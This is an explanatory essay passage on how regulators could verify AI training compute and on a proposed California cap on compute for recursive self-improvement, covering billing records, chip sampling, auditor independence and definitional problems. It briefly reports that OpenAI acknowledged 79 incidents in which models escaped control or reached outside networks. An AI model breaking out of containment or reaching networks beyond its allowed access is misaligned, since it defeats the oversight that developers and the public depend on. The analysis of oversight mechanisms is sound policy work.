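Cloud companies have some of the most useful records, because they bill customers for how many chips they use, of what type and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues (2024), proposes that these companies verify what their customers report. Billing records supply three of the four numbers in the hardware formula. The fourth, utilization, can't exceed 100 percent, so the records also set an upper bound on the number of operations. The earlier run of 16,000 chips for 65 days could not have used more than 9 × 10²⁵. Billing records alone would therefore be enough to show that it was below California's threshold,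 but not whether it was above the EU's.

These records don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers, and a developer may rent from several companies. Some of the largest developers also own their chips. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, so it produces both sets of records.

Counting chips gives a looser bound. A company with 500,000 chips of the kind in the example could do at most about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, or nearly 160 times California's threshold, but an inspector can infer little about any single model from that total. Electricity has the advantage that a utility reads the meter. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws 22.4 megawatts has power for 16,000 chips. But the inspector has to know the type of chip, because newer ones do more work with the same power. *Verification methods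 for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, including energy monitoring, satellite images and inspections of data centres.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a more complete system. The chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on. The developer would record each training run in enough detail for someone to repeat parts of it. Inspectors would take the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each matched a declared run. They would also track chip sales so that a developer couldn't build up an undeclared stock.

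The sample can be small. If an undeclared run uses a fraction q of the chips, and inspectors examine s chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is

(1 − q)^s.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 65 days would take about 44,500 of the example's chips, or 8.9 percent of a stock of 500,000. Inspectors who examined 60 chips would miss such a run less than half a percent of the time. They would miss a run on 500 chips about 94 percent of the time, but a run that small matters less for a law about the largest models. The calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete, since a chip missing from it cannot be sampled, and that nobody can tamper with the stored fingerprints.

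The developer's records need checking too. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer could prove that particular data and code produced a particular model. A successful proof would confirm the number of parameters and the amount of data, the two inputs to the simpler compute formula. But the verifier needs access to material that companies guard closely, and repeating a calculation on different chips can give slightly different results even when everyone is honest. The proof also cannot show that the developer's records include every run.

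| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Chip type, number and hours | Utilization, the purpose of the work, chips the developer owns |
| Chip counts | The most compute a company could have used | How it divided that compute among models |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips were running | Chip type, training or customer use |
| Training logs | That a declared run could have produced the model | Undeclared runs |

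The methods are strongest together because each relies on a different person's records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They conclude that these could eventually let governments verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

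Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and California's SB 53 already protects employees who report certain dangers. Whistleblowers could also reveal what the other records leave out, such as why a developer chose one estimation method over another. The third-party audits in the Illinois law could add another check, but they cover companies' safety practices, according to Encode, an advocacy group that supported the law, so an auditor may still accept the compute total without checking it.

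### A cap on self-improvement

On 7 December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Unlike SB 53, which sets a threshold, the bill includes a cap. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, would review both limits every quarter.

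The labs would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify these reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them.

According to The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research*, Becker's bill was expected to be the legislature's main bill for slowing AI development. It is part of a package that would also impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws had called on AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace, with independent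 verification, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

Becker said the aim was to "make sure humans control AI and not AI controlling humans", and Becker's office describes the bill as a way to keep safety in step with innovation. Bonta argued that California had a particular duty to lead because the industry is based there, and he did not expect Congress to act. His office had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. The company supplied that number too, which is an argument for giving evaluators access to its records.

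### What the cap would have to measure

The bill limits a ratio,

share = R / T,

where R is the compute a lab spends on self-improvement and T is its total compute. Both need a definition. Suppose the cap is 10 percent and a lab uses 100 units of compute a month, half for customers and half for research. If it spends 6 units on self-improvement, that is 6 percent of all its compute but 12 percent of its research compute. Whether the lab complies depends on which total the law uses.

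A cap set as a share of the lab's total also loosens as the business grows. If customers' use doubles from 50 units to 100, the lab's total rises to 150, and a 10 percent cap allows 15 units of self-improvement instead of 10, even though self-improvement is no safer. The lab benefits from raising the total that sets its limit, much as a borrower benefits from raising the reported price of collateral. A cap on R itself, stated in operations, would avoid this, but it would restrict a large lab more than a small one relative to its size.

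R is harder to measure than T because the same chips can do either kind of work and no meter distinguishes the two. Developers already use models to write code, generate training data and score other models' answers. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A strict reading would exclude any project in which an engineer approves the final design. If the definition instead covered every use of AI in building AI, it would include much of these developers' ordinary work.

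Even with an agreed definition, somebody has to decide whether to count only the compute that AI agents use themselves or also the compute used by the jobs they start. Suppose agents at the lab in the example use 1 percent of its compute to plan experiments, and the experiments use another 30 percent. The lab is at 1 percent if only the agents' own computing counts, and at 31 percent, three times the cap, if the experiments count too. Including the experiments is closer to the purpose of the bill, since they produce the better model, but it requires a record of who or what started each job.

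The word "safety" would raise a similar problem in the monthly reports. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also more useful and easier to sell. An honest lab could count that work as safety or not. If a large safety share brings praise or a looser cap, labs will have reason to count it as safety, and the figures will become less informative for the reasons Frankel and Kartik give.

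The lab's engineers would have to classify the jobs first, because only they know what each job was for. Evaluators could then inspect a random sample of jobs, as Shavit's inspectors would sample chips. They could also require a lab that changes its definitions to report under both the old and new definitions for several months. JPMorgan's investors would have learned a lot from seeing the $132 million and $66 million figures together.

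The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal bill led by Representatives Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would begin with a study of how to measure self-improvement. A federal centre would track how far AI is building AI, which Harrigan said the country needed to understand before the technology "outruns our ability to measure it". The bill lets evaluators ask developers for their metrics and methods. That is sensible, since nobody else has the data, but it means evaluators would start from metrics the developers chose.

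### Adjusting the cap and paying the evaluators

Quarterly review would let Cal OES respond to drift faster than the state can with its compute threshold, which only the legislature can change. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a fixed amount of compute achieves after three months what previously took

2^(3/8) ≈ 1.30

times as much. To allow the same amount of progress, the office would have to lower the cap by about 23 percent each quarter, even if the labs' total compute stayed the same. The eight-month figure is only a rough guide to progress in self-improvement. If self-improvement works as its supporters hope and its critics fear, the rate would itself speed up.

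The waiting period is easier to check because it is measured in time, but it needs a starting point. Labs save many versions of a model during training and may keep improving one after release. The law would have to specify which version counts as new and which event starts the period, or each lab would decide for itself.

Sacks's objection to a federal threshold, that compliance costs weigh most on small companies, is weaker against a rule that covers only five leading labs. But a lab ranked sixth could devote any share it liked to self-improvement, and might catch up partly for that reason. The state would also need a way to measure which labs are "moving fastest", and would probably have to rely on the labs for much of the data.

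A stronger objection is that the bill could require heavy reporting from labs without slowing anything, if most of the relevant work falls outside the definition. The public would still see a reassuring percentage. A policy director at the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the bill with Encode, called it one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Whether it is depends largely on the definitions and the evaluators.

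An experiment in India gives some reason to think that evaluators can be made reliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

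The Gujarat reforms might achieve less at an AI lab, because the purpose of a computing job is harder to re-measure than a smokestack's emissions. They would still remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Becker says the cost of independent evaluation is still under discussion, and the Gujarat results suggest that who pays for it matters as much as how much it costs.
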